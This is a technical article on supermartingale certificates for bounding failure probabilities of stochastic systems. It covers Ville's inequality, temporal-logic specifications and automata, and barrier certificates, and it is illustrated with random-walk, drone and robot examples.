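# Supermartingale certificates for bounding the probability that a stochastic system fails

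## Stochastic systems, failure probabilities and supermartingales

A supermartingale certificate is a function on the states of a stochastic system that gives a proven bound on the probability that the system ever fails. The simplest kind assigns each state a non-negative number, which must be at least 1 wherever the system has failed. From every state, the function's expected value after one step must be no greater than its current value. If these conditions hold, a run from state $s$ fails with probability at most the function's value at $s$, however long the run lasts and however many states there are. A useful certificate therefore has a value much less than 1 where the system starts. Researchers use such certificates for machines subject to random disturbances, randomised algorithms, and programs that draw random numbers.

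### Markov chains, controllers and decision processes

The state of a small drone hovering in gusty wind can be described by two numbers, its height and vertical speed. Ten times a second, the controller reads the state and sets the thrust, and a gust adds a random push, moving the drone to a new state. If the gusts are independent of one another, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the thrust. This makes the system a Markov decision process, a random process in which a controller chooses actions. The controller, which many papers call a policy, is the rule that picks each action from the present state and, if the designer allows it, a finite memory. Once the designer fixes a controller that uses only the present state, no choices remain, so the drone's flight is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only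 on the present state.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, write such a system as a single update equation,

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, W_t; \kappa),$$

where $X_t$ is the state, $W_t$ is the disturbance (a fresh, independent draw from the same distribution at every step) and $\kappa$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the controller. The equation is less restrictive than it looks. If gusts last for several ticks, so that a push now makes another push likelier, then height and speed no longer suffice to predict what comes next, and the modeller adds the wind speed to the state. A controller with finite memory gets the same treatment: its memory becomes part of the state.

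Suppose failure means that the drone touches the ground, and we want the probability that this ever happens. If there were only finitely many states, a computer could find it by solving linear equations. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of eventually failing from state $s$. Then $p(s)=1$ at the failed states, and everywhere else $p(s)$ is the average of $p$ over the possible next states, which gives one linear equation for each state. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) lists the standard techniques, among them linear programming, value and policy iteration on a table with one entry per state, and algorithms that compress the table into decision diagrams. They all need a finite state space, but the drone's heights and speeds form a continuum, so the table would need uncountably many entries. One option is to divide the continuum into a finite grid and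 analyse that instead, but certificates make the grid unnecessary.

### A random walk that stops at zero

The same problem occurs in a much simpler system, an example Abate and colleagues use in the 2025 paper. The state is a non-negative whole number. From any positive number, it goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49. Once it reaches 0, it stays there. The state might represent a gambler's money or the charge in a battery, and for now 0 counts as failure.

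The equations are $p(0)=1$ and $p(x)=0.51\,p(x+1)+0.49\,p(x-1)$ for every $x>0$. They have infinitely many solutions, because $p(x)=a+(1-a)(49/51)^x$ satisfies them for any number $a$. A second endpoint would add a condition that makes the solution unique, but this walk has none. The true failure probability is the smallest nonnegative solution, $(49/51)^x$. A walk that starts at 10 therefore fails with probability about 0.6703, even though it drifts upward.

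If we cut the walk off at a large number, such as 50, and count every run that gets there as safe, the equations give a failure probability of 0.62, which is too low. Such an underestimate is dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is. Correcting it requires an argument about the infinitely many states beyond the cut.

A certificate needs less than the exact solution. It replaces the equations with inequalities, and any non-negative function that satisfies them gives a valid bound, so nobody has to find the smallest one. To state the inequalities one needs a single operation. Let $V$ be a function that assigns a number to each state. Its post-expectation $PV(s)$ is the expected value of $V$ one step after state $s$. On the walk, for $x>0$,

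$$PV(x)=0.51\,V(x+1)+0.49\,V(x-1),$$

and $PV(0)=V(0)$, because the walk stays put at 0. (Where the next state can fall anywhere in a continuum, an integral takes the place of the sum.) For $V(x)=x$ this gives $PV(x)=x+0.02$, which is the upward drift. For $V(x)=0.98^x$ it gives

$$PV(x)=0.98^x\,(0.51\times 0.98+0.49/0.98)=0.9998\times 0.98^x,$$

so this second function falls slightly in expectation at every positive state, and holds still at 0.

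The literature on programs uses the opposite name for the same quantity. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, call it the pre-expectation because they write it as an expression in the variables before the step. Their running example is a loop in which a tortoise and a hare race until the hare is ahead. The tortoise's position $t$ starts at 30 and increases by 1 on each pass. The hare's position $h$ starts at 0 and, with probability one half on each pass, increases by a random amount between 0 and 10. Since $h$ increases by 2.5 per pass on average, the tortoise's move adds 5 to $5t-2h$ and the hare's subtracts 5 on average, so the pre-expectation of $5t-2h$ equals its current value.

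### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A random process is a martingale if its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value, and a supermartingale if that expectation is at most the present value. The names come from gambling, where a martingale is a player's fortune in a fair game. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) describes a supermartingale as the sequence of fortunes in an unfair game. "Super" refers to the present value, which is at or above the expected next value. If a certificate $V$ satisfies $PV(s)\le V(s)$ at every state, then its values $V(X_0), V(X_1), V(X_2),\dots$ along a run form a supermartingale.

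What makes this useful is an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Let $M_0, M_1, M_2,\dots$ be a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at $M_0=v$. Then for any level $c>0$,

$$\Pr(M_t\ge c \text{ for some } t)\;\le\; v/c.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\tau$ be the first time at which the process is at $c$ or above, with $\tau=\infty$ if that never happens. Now freeze the process at $\tau$, so that from then on it keeps the value it had when it reached the level. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, because before $\tau$ it moves exactly as the original does and afterwards it does not move at all. So at any time $N$ its expected value is at most $v$. Split that expected value into two parts. The runs that have reached the level by time $N$ sit at $c$ or higher, and contribute at least $c\cdot\Pr(\tau\le N)$. The others contribute at least 0. Hence

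$$v\;\ge\; c\cdot \Pr(\tau\le N).$$

This holds for every $N$. As $N$ grows, the probabilities on the right increase towards the probability of ever reaching the level, so that probability is also at most $v/c$. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the same argument in formal notation.

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the process crosses the level for some $t$, while Markov's inequality gives the same bound $v/c$ only for one time fixed in advance. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that Ville's result is strictly stronger. Summing Markov's bound over infinitely many times gives infinity, so it doesn't usefully bound the probability of ever crossing the level. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) illustrates Ville's result with simulation. If a very large number of runs each went on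 forever, only a small fraction of them would ever cross the level.

Other inequalities for martingales do depend on the number of steps. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan mostly use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the probability that a process strays far within $n$ steps if each step is small. They use it to prove that the sum of 500 random numbers between 0 and 1 lies between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. The inequality applies here because the loop that adds the numbers runs exactly 500 times. Ville's inequality is the natural tool for a system meant to run indefinitely.

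The result is false without the condition that the process never goes negative. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. If she must stop when she is broke, her chance of ever holding 10 dollars is at most 1/10. If she can borrow without limit, her fortune is still a martingale, but she reaches 10 dollars with probability 1 because a fair walk on the integers visits every integer. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) use this classic result in one of their examples. The proof fails at the step where the remaining runs "contribute at least 0", because the runs in which she is in debt contribute negative amounts.

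For the walk, the function $0.98^x$ is non-negative, does not rise in expectation, and equals 1 only at the failed state. Failing is therefore the same event as the function reaching 1, so Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability from a start at 10 by $0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$. This bound is correct but well above the true probability of 0.6703. The function $(49/51)^x$ has a post-expectation equal to its value at every state, and its bound is exact.

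To get from the first function to the second, Kushner advises raising the first to a higher power, which tightens the bound as long as the result still passes the one-step check. On the walk, the power cannot be raised far. The square of $0.98^x$ is $0.9604^x$, which fails the check because its post-expectation is about 1.000008 times its present value. The bound it would give, 0.668, is false because it lies below the true probability. A function that fails the one-step condition even slightly cannot be relied on for a bound, so rounding errors matter when computers search for these functions.

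### Almost-sure and quantitative claims

Two kinds of claim are common in this literature. An almost-sure claim is that something happens with probability 1, while a quantitative claim bounds a probability by a number. On the walk, "the run eventually reaches either 0 or 50" is almost surely true from any start in between. Neither "the run eventually reaches 0" nor "the run never reaches 0" is almost surely true, so these can only be given quantitative guarantees. Abate and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that probability bounds matter when neither a worst-case nor an almost-sure guarantee is available and some risk of failure must be tolerated.

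Almost-sure claims allow exceptional runs with total probability zero, such as a walk that alternates between 10 and 11 forever. They also may not bound how long an event takes. Abate and Ichtchenko describe a casino gambler who starts with money and bets on a fair coin. She falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses until she does is infinite. Quantitative claims can be true but useless. For example, the constant function 1 satisfies every condition on the walk, but proves only that the failure probability is at most 1.

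### Related proof methods and their history

The method of checking single steps to answer a question about whole runs is older than its probabilistic form. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, which behave like an energy that never increases along the motion of a system without noise. If the energy $V$ starts below a level $\lambda$, it stays below $\lambda$ forever. Kushner compares this with the noisy case, where only the expected energy does not increase. A run that starts at $x$ may then cross the level, with probability at most $V(x)/\lambda$, which is Ville's inequality again. He remarks that the bound could be zero everywhere below the level only if the problem had no noise.

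Computer scientists have two related tools, ranking functions and inductive invariants, and each has a probabilistic version. A ranking function proves that a loop ends because it is a non-negative whole number that drops on every pass. Its probabilistic version, the ranking supermartingale, only has to drop by a fixed amount in expectation. In the race above, the tortoise's lead $t-h$ shrinks by 1.5 per pass on average, so Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the loop ends almost surely, even though an unlucky run could go on forever. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the start and that no single step can leave, so every run stays inside it. Its probabilistic version, the stochastic invariant, is a region that runs may leave, with a certificate that bounds the probability that they do.

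In all these cases, someone still has to find the function. In an early technical report, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, Kushner warned that much would depend on finding suitable functions and that this is no easier with noise than without. The report already compares controllers by how far they lower the bound $V(x)/\lambda$.

This work begins with Ville's thesis of 1939. In a 1955 summary of his career, published as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), Ville recalls that he wanted to repair Richard von Mises's definition of probability, and did so by asking which betting strategies could make a gambler rich without limit. Joseph Doob, who later built much of the theory of martingales, credited Ville as "the first to study them systematically". Kushner brought supermartingales into control theory, notably in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability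 and Control*. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) introduced functions that bound the probability of reaching an unsafe set, and showed that a computer can find them by convex optimisation for systems with polynomial dynamics. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan applied martingale analysis to probabilistic programs in 2013. These earlier certificates covered fairly simple requirements, such as staying safe or finishing. The 2024 paper by Abate and colleagues gave the first certificate for all omega-regular properties, which are properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, such as "the drone returns to its charger again and again". That certificate covered only almost-sure claims, and their 2025 paper added probability bounds. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) then presented strictly more powerful certificates.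 The strongest exists for every Markov chain that satisfies its property almost surely, but its values are probability distributions, which makes it hard to compute. In May 2026, Abate and Ichtchenko achieved the same completeness with ordinary numbers as values, for systems whose states can be listed as 0, 1, 2 and so on. The newest certificates, in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026), relax the requirement that values never go negative. They cover only almost-sure claims, but in the paper's experiments the relaxation made automated searches succeed substantially more often.

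## Stating the requirement in temporal logic and as an automaton

The simplest failure is reaching a failed state, but most requirements involve more than avoiding one. For example, "The robot never crashes, and it returns to its dock again and again" forbids one kind of state and requires infinitely many visits to another. An engineer translates such a sentence into a temporal logic formula and the formula into a small automaton, then runs the automaton alongside the system. The requirement becomes a condition on which states the combined system visits and how often, and a certificate can bound the probability that this condition holds.

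### Linear temporal logic

The translation starts with a labelling function, which maps each state to the basic statements that are true in it, such as *crash* or *dock*. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines each basic statement by an inequality over the state variables, so *crash* might mean "height at most 0". A run of the system then becomes an infinite sequence of labels. A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, is either true or false of such a sequence.

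| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,a$ | $a$ holds at the next step |
| $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | $a$ holds now or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\,a$ | $a$ holds now and at every later step |
| $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ | $b$ holds now or later, and $a$ holds at every step before that |

*Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines two of these operators as abbreviations: $\mathsf{F}\,a$ is short for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,a$, and $\mathsf{G}\,a$ is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg a$. Operators can also be combined, and their order matters. $\mathsf{GF}\,dock$ means that at every moment a docking is happening or still to come, so the robot docks infinitely often. $\mathsf{FG}\,dock$ means that from some moment on the robot never leaves the dock.

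### Adding a probability

An LTL formula describes one run, but a random system has many possible runs. The probability operator $\mathsf{P}$ turns an LTL formula $\varphi$ into a formula $\mathsf{P}_{\ge p}[\varphi]$, which is true at a state if a run from that state satisfies $\varphi$ with probability at least $p$. PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities for finite systems, accepts requirements like $\mathsf{P}_{<0.1}[\mathsf{F}\,fail]$. The random walk of the previous section, started at 10, violates $\mathsf{P}_{<0.1}[\mathsf{F}(x=0)]$ because it reaches 0 with probability 0.67.

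Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, lets these operators nest. A lecture by Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, divides its formulas into state formulas and path formulas. $\mathsf{P}_{\ge p}[\varphi]$ is a state formula, true or false at each state, so it can stand inside another formula wherever a label could. On the walk one can write

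$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.4}\big[\mathsf{F}\;\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.5}[\mathsf{G}(x>0)]\big],$$

which demands that, with probability at least 0.4, the walk reaches a state from which it has at least an even chance of never hitting 0.

An automaton that reads a single run cannot check the inner formula, because the formula also depends on runs that did not happen. Take a run that climbs from 10 to 20 and keeps climbing. If the walk goes up with probability 0.51, state 20 satisfies the inner formula. If the probability is 0.49, the walk hits 0 almost surely from every positive state, so none of them satisfies it. The same run is possible in both systems. An omega-regular property is a set of runs, so it contains this run in both systems or in neither. Omega-regular properties therefore cannot express formulas like this one, contrary to a passing remark by Henzinger and colleagues that they subsume computation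 tree logics.

Certificates directly handle a single probability operator around a single omega-regular property. To prove a nested formula, one works from the inside out. The inner formula above is true from 18 upwards, because $(49/51)^{18}$ is the first power below one half. The looser certificate $0.98^x$ proves it only from 35 upwards, so $x\ge 35$ becomes the new label. The walk reaches this region from 10 with probability 0.44, which is enough for the outer formula, although the probability of reaching 18 is 0.64. Using the smaller region is safe here because it makes the final bound too low. If a "not" stood in front of the inner formula, a region that is too small would make the final bound too high.

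### Types of requirement

Most practical requirements belong to one of a few types.

| Type | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot never crashes. | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg crash$ |
| Reachability | The robot docks at some point. | $\mathsf{F}\,dock$ |
| Reach-avoid | The robot docks, and does not crash before it does. | $\neg crash\;\mathsf{U}\;dock$ |
| Recurrence | The robot docks again and again. | $\mathsf{GF}\,dock$ |
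| Persistence | From some point on, the robot stays on its track. | $\mathsf{FG}\,track$ |
| Reactivity | If orders keep arriving, the robot keeps delivering. | $\mathsf{FG}\,\neg order \,\vee\, \mathsf{GF}\,deliver$ |

Reactivity is the most general class. A reactivity property consists of one or more clauses joined by "and", each requiring that one thing happens only finitely often or another happens infinitely often. Every omega-regular property can be put in this form with the help of an automaton.

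A disjunction inside a clause can hold with probability 1 even when neither half does. In an example from Abate and colleagues' 2024 paper, a process starts at 0 and flips a fair coin once, then either counts up through the positive numbers forever or runs down through the odd negative ones. "Even infinitely often" and "negative from some time on" each have probability one half, but their disjunction has probability 1. The earlier proof rules, which covered recurrence and persistence separately, could not establish this.

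Several of the simpler types have their own certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) lists certificates that give probability bounds for reachability, safety, reach-avoid and persistence. An engineer who needs only safety can therefore use a much simpler proof rule than one who needs reactivity.

### Finite and unlimited horizons

All the formulas in the table range over unlimited time. A requirement over a finite horizon, such as that the robot does not crash in its first $N$ steps, is weaker, and the probability of failure can be much smaller. Starting from 10, the walk needs at least ten steps to reach 0, and it does so in exactly ten with probability $0.49^{10}\approx 0.0008$. With unlimited time, it reaches 0 with probability 0.67.

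Sometimes only a finite-horizon bound is useful. Suppose that gusts give a drone a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at every step, whatever its controller does. The drone eventually crashes with probability 1, so no upper bound below 1 is possible over unlimited time. Over one hour, at ten steps a second, it crashes with probability of about 3.5%, which a finite-horizon certificate could bound. However, we can't tell from any finite part of a run whether a recurrence, persistence or reactivity property holds. A good bound over unlimited time, where one exists, also covers every shorter mission, so the mission length need not be fixed in advance.

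### A robot that must not crash and must keep docking

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor as the walk does, one metre at a time. The edge of a stairwell is at 0, where the robot falls, so that position is labelled *crash*. A charging rail runs along the wall from 3 metres onwards, and every position there is labelled *dock*. The requirement is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg crash \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,dock$.

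An automaton with three states, *seeking*, *docked* and *crashed*, can track the requirement. It starts in *seeking*. From *seeking* or *docked*, the label *crash* leads to *crashed*, the label *dock* leads to *docked*, and an empty label leads to *seeking*. A run meets the requirement exactly when the automaton visits *docked* infinitely often, because after a crash the automaton stays in *crashed* forever.

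Each state of the product system pairs the robot's position with the automaton's state. At each step the robot moves at random, and the automaton moves according to the label of the position the robot is leaving. Here is a short, unlucky run from 2 metres.

| Step | Position | Label | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | seeking |
| 1 | 3 | dock | seeking |
| 2 | 2 | none | docked |
| 3 | 1 | none | seeking |
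| 4 | 0 | crash | seeking |
| 5 | 0 | crash | crashed |

The automaton lags the robot by one step, but this does not affect what happens infinitely often. The product is again a Markov chain. From (2, seeking) it moves to (3, seeking) with probability 0.51 and to (1, seeking) with probability 0.49. Abate and colleagues point out that the automaton's state alone would not form a Markov chain, because the chance of moving from *seeking* to *docked* depends on where the robot is. A certificate for the requirement is therefore a function on pairs, and it may take different values at (2, seeking) and (2, docked).

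For this robot, we can easily calculate the probability of meeting the requirement by hand. A run that never falls drifts away from the edge and is on the rail infinitely often, so the probability is $1-(49/51)^2\approx 0.077$.

### Deterministic Streett automata

The robot's automaton is a deterministic Streett automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each current state and label. It also has a list of pairs $(A_1,B_1),\dots,(A_k,B_k)$ of subsets of $Q$. It accepts a sequence of labels if, for every pair $(A_i,B_i)$, its run visits $A_i$ only finitely often or visits $B_i$ infinitely often. The robot's automaton needs only one pair, $(Q,\{docked\})$. Every run visits $Q$ infinitely often, so an accepted run must visit *docked* infinitely often.

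A pair can also use only the first option. Abate and colleagues consider a number $x$ that must settle between $-1$ and $1$ without first falling below $-1$, which is written $(x\ge -1)\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathsf{G}(-1\le x\le 1)$. Three automaton states suffice: *above*, *inside*, and a trap called *below*. The pair $(\{above, below\},\emptyset)$ requires the run to eventually leave *above* and *below* for good, so it must end up *inside*.

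Every omega-regular property has a deterministic Streett automaton. Engineers can build one using existing software that produces deterministic Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition is the negation of Streett's. They translate the negation of the requirement into a Rabin automaton, then negate its acceptance condition. Because the resulting automaton is deterministic, its product with the system satisfies the Streett condition with exactly the probability that the original system satisfies the requirement. Abate and Ichtchenko state this equality for general state spaces. A drawback is that the usual proof rules need a separate certificate function for each pair in the Streett condition.

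### Büchi automata and choices that lose probability

A Büchi automaton has a simpler condition: the run must visit a single set of accepting states infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, but nondeterministic ones can express every omega-regular property. A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions from a state for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if at least one choice of transitions gives an accepting run.

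An automaton can choose its moves with hindsight when the sequence is fixed, but in a running system it must choose before it knows what comes next. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that reads an endless sequence of the letters *a* and *b* and must predict the next letter with each move. It accepts every sequence, because for each one some series of predictions is right throughout. But if a fair coin picks the letters, $n$ predictions in a row are right with probability $1/2^n$, so the product accepts with probability 0 even though every run satisfies the property.

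A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts the choices enough to fix this problem. Its states are divided into two parts. The first may contain choices. In the second, every label leads to exactly one next state, and no transition leads back to the first. The accepting states are in the second part, so an accepting run makes only finitely many choices. These automata can express all omega-regular properties, and Hahn and colleagues note that the usual constructions give the right probability in finite Markov decision processes, provided the choices are the best possible.

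The controller now has to make the automaton's choices as well as any it makes for the system, and poor choices can lower the probability that the product accepts. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with $\mathsf{FG}\,a$. Their automaton waits in its initial state, and each time it reads an *a* it can either keep waiting or move to an accepting state. From there, a single label without *a* sends it to a trap. If the system satisfies $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ with probability $p$ but the controller always chooses to wait, the product accepts with probability 0.

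Committing too early also lowers the probability that the product accepts, as the robot in the corridor shows. Starting at 2 metres, it stays on the rail from some point on with probability 0.0769. If the controller commits as soon as the robot first touches the rail, at 3 metres, the product accepts with probability only 0.027, because the robot often rolls back off. If the controller waits until the robot is 100 metres out, the probability is 0.0768. Waiting longer never closes the gap completely, because the robot might still come back from any distance. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the probability in the product is a lower bound on the true one however the controller chooses, so the error is always on the safe side.

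### Shift invariance

A property is shift-invariant if deleting the first state of a run, or adding one in front, never changes whether the run satisfies it. Recurrence, persistence and reactivity are shift-invariant because they concern only what happens infinitely often. For a shift-invariant property, the probability of satisfying it from any state equals its post-expectation, the expected value of that probability after one step, and states where the goal is already met need no special rules. Abate and Ichtchenko also use shift invariance to show that suitable certificates exist.

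Reachability lacks this feature. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … satisfies $\mathsf{F}(x=0)$, but without its first state it does not. (The walk itself cannot produce this sequence, since it stops at 0, but the definition covers all sequences of states.) In the 2025 paper, Abate and colleagues use an automaton to turn $\mathsf{F}(x=0)$ on this walk into a recurrence property, which has the feature. The automaton needs only two states, *not yet* and *reached*. It moves from the first to the second when $x=0$ and never moves back. In the product, the requirement becomes "visit *reached* infinitely often". The sequence above becomes (0, not yet), (1, reached), (2, reached), and so on. It still satisfies the new requirement without its first pair, because the automaton's state records that 0 has been visited. The walk satisfies the new requirement with the same probability as the original one.

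### Specification errors

A certificate proves the formula as written, which may not be what the engineer meant. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people write and read LTL. When translating English sentences into formulas, students got 47% wrong in each of two survey rounds, and researchers who already knew LTL got 28% wrong. The most common mistake was a missing $\mathsf{G}$. If someone writes $\neg crash$ instead of $\mathsf{G}\,\neg crash$, the formula concerns only the first state, and a valid certificate will show that it holds with probability 1. Reading formulas was easier, but half of the students in one round thought $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ allows $b$ never to happen, an interpretation under which a robot that stands still forever meets the reach-avoid requirement.

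Language models make the same kind of mistake. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o turned only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into correct formulas when given no examples. One of its formulas required an output at the moment the system entered a mode, which the original requirement did not. More recent models may well do better, but a person still has to check the timing in their formulas.

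A correct formula can also rest on a wrong labelling. If *crash* means that the drone's height is exactly 0 and the gusts follow a continuous distribution, the model gives a crash probability zero, because the height jumps past 0, for example from 0.1 to −0.2 metres. The label has to be "height at most 0". Even then, it covers only the moments at which the model records a state, so it can miss the drone touching the ground between two of them.

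A requirement that contains an "if" holds trivially when its condition is false. The reactivity formula in the table is true of a robot that never delivers anything, as long as orders stop coming. Abate and Ichtchenko give a four-state chain in which some runs satisfy a Streett pair this way, by visiting $A$ once, never visiting $B$, and staying forever in a state outside both. A simple check is to bound the probability that orders keep arriving. If that probability is close to zero, the certificate provides almost no information about deliveries.

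Finally, $\mathsf{F}\,dock$ sets no deadline, and $\mathsf{GF}\,dock$ doesn't limit the time between dockings. A robot that docks at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies $\mathsf{GF}\,dock$, even though each gap is ten times the last. If the battery lasts 500 steps, the requirement should be that the robot always docks again within 500 steps. The automaton counts the steps since the last docking and moves to a trap if the count passes 500. This limit turns repeated docking into a safety requirement, which a simpler certificate can handle.

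## Bounding the probability of ever entering an unsafe region

Safety requirements, such as "the robot never crashes", have the simplest proof rule. An engineer chooses a region $I$ that contains no unsafe state, and looks for a function $V$ that meets three conditions:

- $V(s)\ge 0$ at every state,
- $V(s)\ge 1$ at every state outside $I$,
- $PV(s)\le V(s)$ at every state in $I$.

The probability that a run ever leaves $I$ is then at most the expected value of $V$ at the start. For a known starting state $s_0$, this is $V(s_0)$. If we know only that the run starts in a given set, the largest value of $V$ on that set is a valid bound. A run cannot reach an unsafe state without leaving $I$, so the same number bounds the probability of ever failing. The region $I$ and the function $V$ together form a stochastic invariant, which Abate and colleagues call the most basic form of quantitative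 certificate.

To prove this, we freeze the run when it first leaves $I$. Until then, by the third condition, the expected next value of $V$ is at most its current value, so the values of $V$ along the frozen run form a non-negative supermartingale. If the run leaves $I$, it freezes at a state where $V$ is at least 1, so Ville's inequality gives the bound.

Because of the freezing, the third condition only has to hold inside $I$. This helps with a system like a drone, whose flight model no longer applies once it hits the ground.

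A random walk goes up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and fails if it reaches 0. Let $I$ be the positive numbers. From a start at 100, the exact certificate $V(x)=(49/51)^x$ gives a probability of 0.018 of ever failing. If we trust the model only from 50 upwards, we can take $I=\{50,51,\dots\}$ and $V(x)=(49/51)^{x-49}$, which is at least 1 everywhere outside $I$. The bound rises to 0.13 because it now covers every run that reaches 49, including those that would have recovered.

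### Barrier certificates and repulsing supermartingales

In control theory this rule is called a stochastic barrier certificate. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced it in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* for continuous-time systems, including hybrid systems, which switch between several laws of motion. Instead of a region $I$, the barrier rule uses a set of initial states, where $V$ must be at most some number $\gamma$, and a set of unsafe states, where $V$ must be at least 1. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set is then at most $\gamma$. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, also treat the worst-case version, in which the certificate proves that no run from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set.

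Barrier rules often cover a run only until it leaves a bounded set. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, check their conditions on such a set and stop the run when it leaves, so a drone that flies out over the top of the set and crashes later does not count as a failure. To cover such runs, the engineer has to treat everything outside the set as unsafe. In discrete time, one large gust can carry the state far beyond the set in a single step, so $V$ must be non-negative wherever the state may land. Otherwise, negative values outside the set could lower $PV$ and let an invalid function pass the check.

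People who analyse probabilistic programs call these functions repulsing supermartingales, and they use two kinds. Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues (2018) compare them in *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs*. The non-negative kind follows the barrier rule, extended to programs in which some choices are neither random nor fixed in advance. At such a choice, the rule uses the option with the largest value of $V$, so the bound holds whichever option is taken.

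The other kind of certificate is a function $\eta$ that may take negative values. It is negative at the start and non-negative at the failed states, falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in expectation at each step, and never changes by more than $\kappa$ in one step. Applying the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality at each time and summing over all times gives the bound. On the walk we can take $\eta(x)=-x$, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\kappa=1$. From a start at 100, the formula gives 746, which is useless as a bound on a probability. It drops below 1 only for starts of 441 or more, where the true probability is at most about 0.00000002. Still, Takisaka and colleagues proved that the failure probability is strictly less than 1 whenever such an $\eta$ exists, even if the formula gives a number above 1.

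Neither kind of certificate gave the better result in every experiment. One test was a walk between 0 and 10 that starts at 5 and moves away from failure with probability 0.6. Its true failure probability is 0.116. The search for a non-negative function gave a bound of 0.505, while the other method proved only that the probability is below 1. Another walk starts one step from failure, moves away with probability 0.75 and has no upper limit. The search found no non-negative certificate for this walk, but the other method still proved a probability below 1. A search limited to straight lines must fail on such a walk, because a line that goes down as the walk moves away from failure eventually becomes negative.

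### Bounds for a limited number of steps

Where every step carries some unavoidable risk, only a finite-horizon bound is useful. The rule for a horizon of $T$ steps lets the function rise a little. If $PV(s)\le V(s)+c$ on $I$, and the other two conditions hold as before, then a run leaves $I$ within $T$ steps with probability at most

$$V(s_0)+cT.$$

This holds because the sum $V(X_t)+c(T-t)$, which adds $c$ to $V$ for each remaining step, is a non-negative supermartingale up to the horizon. Its second term drops by $c$ at each step, which offsets any expected rise in the first. The sum starts at $V(s_0)+cT$ and is at least 1 when the run leaves $I$.

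We can apply this to the walk with the piecewise linear function $V(x)=\max(0,\,1-x/100)$. The walk starts at 100, where $V$ is 0. Between 1 and 99, $V$ falls by 0.0002 per step in expectation, and above 100 it stays at 0. It rises in expectation only at 100, where the walk goes down to 99 with probability 0.49 and $V$ goes from 0 to 0.01, so $c=0.49\times 0.01=0.0049$. The bound is 0.049 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 100, and it exceeds 1 from step 205. The walk cannot fail in fewer than 100 steps, and it fails in exactly 100 with probability $0.49^{100}$, about $10^{-31}$.

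The bound is poor because of the shape of $V$. For the same system, the exponential function gives a bound of 0.018 for all time, which is tighter than the line's bound from the fourth step on. The line has a kink at 100, and the rule adds 0.0049 for every step as if the walk spent the whole time at that kink. A large bound may therefore mean only that $V$ was a poor choice.

### Contraction, and functions that depend on the time left

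Many controllers pull a system back towards a set point, so $V$ tends to shrink when it is large. The constant $c$ alone ignores this. Santoyo and colleagues use a condition, which they trace back to Kushner, that includes a contraction factor $q<1$:

$$PV(s)\le q\,V(s)+c \quad\text{on } I.$$

If $c\le 1-q$, the probability of leaving $I$ within $T$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-V(s_0))(1-c)^T.$$

This bound equals the probability of failing within $T$ steps for a system that fails at the start with probability $V(s_0)$ and at each later step independently with probability $c$. It is at most $V(s_0)+cT$. If $c>1-q$, the bound is $q^T V(s_0)+(1-q^T)\,c/(1-q)$ instead.

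For the walk, the straight line also satisfies the new condition, with $q=0.9951$ and the same $c$. This lowers the bound after 100 steps from 0.49 to 0.39. The bound never reaches 1, but it is 0.993 after 1,000 steps.

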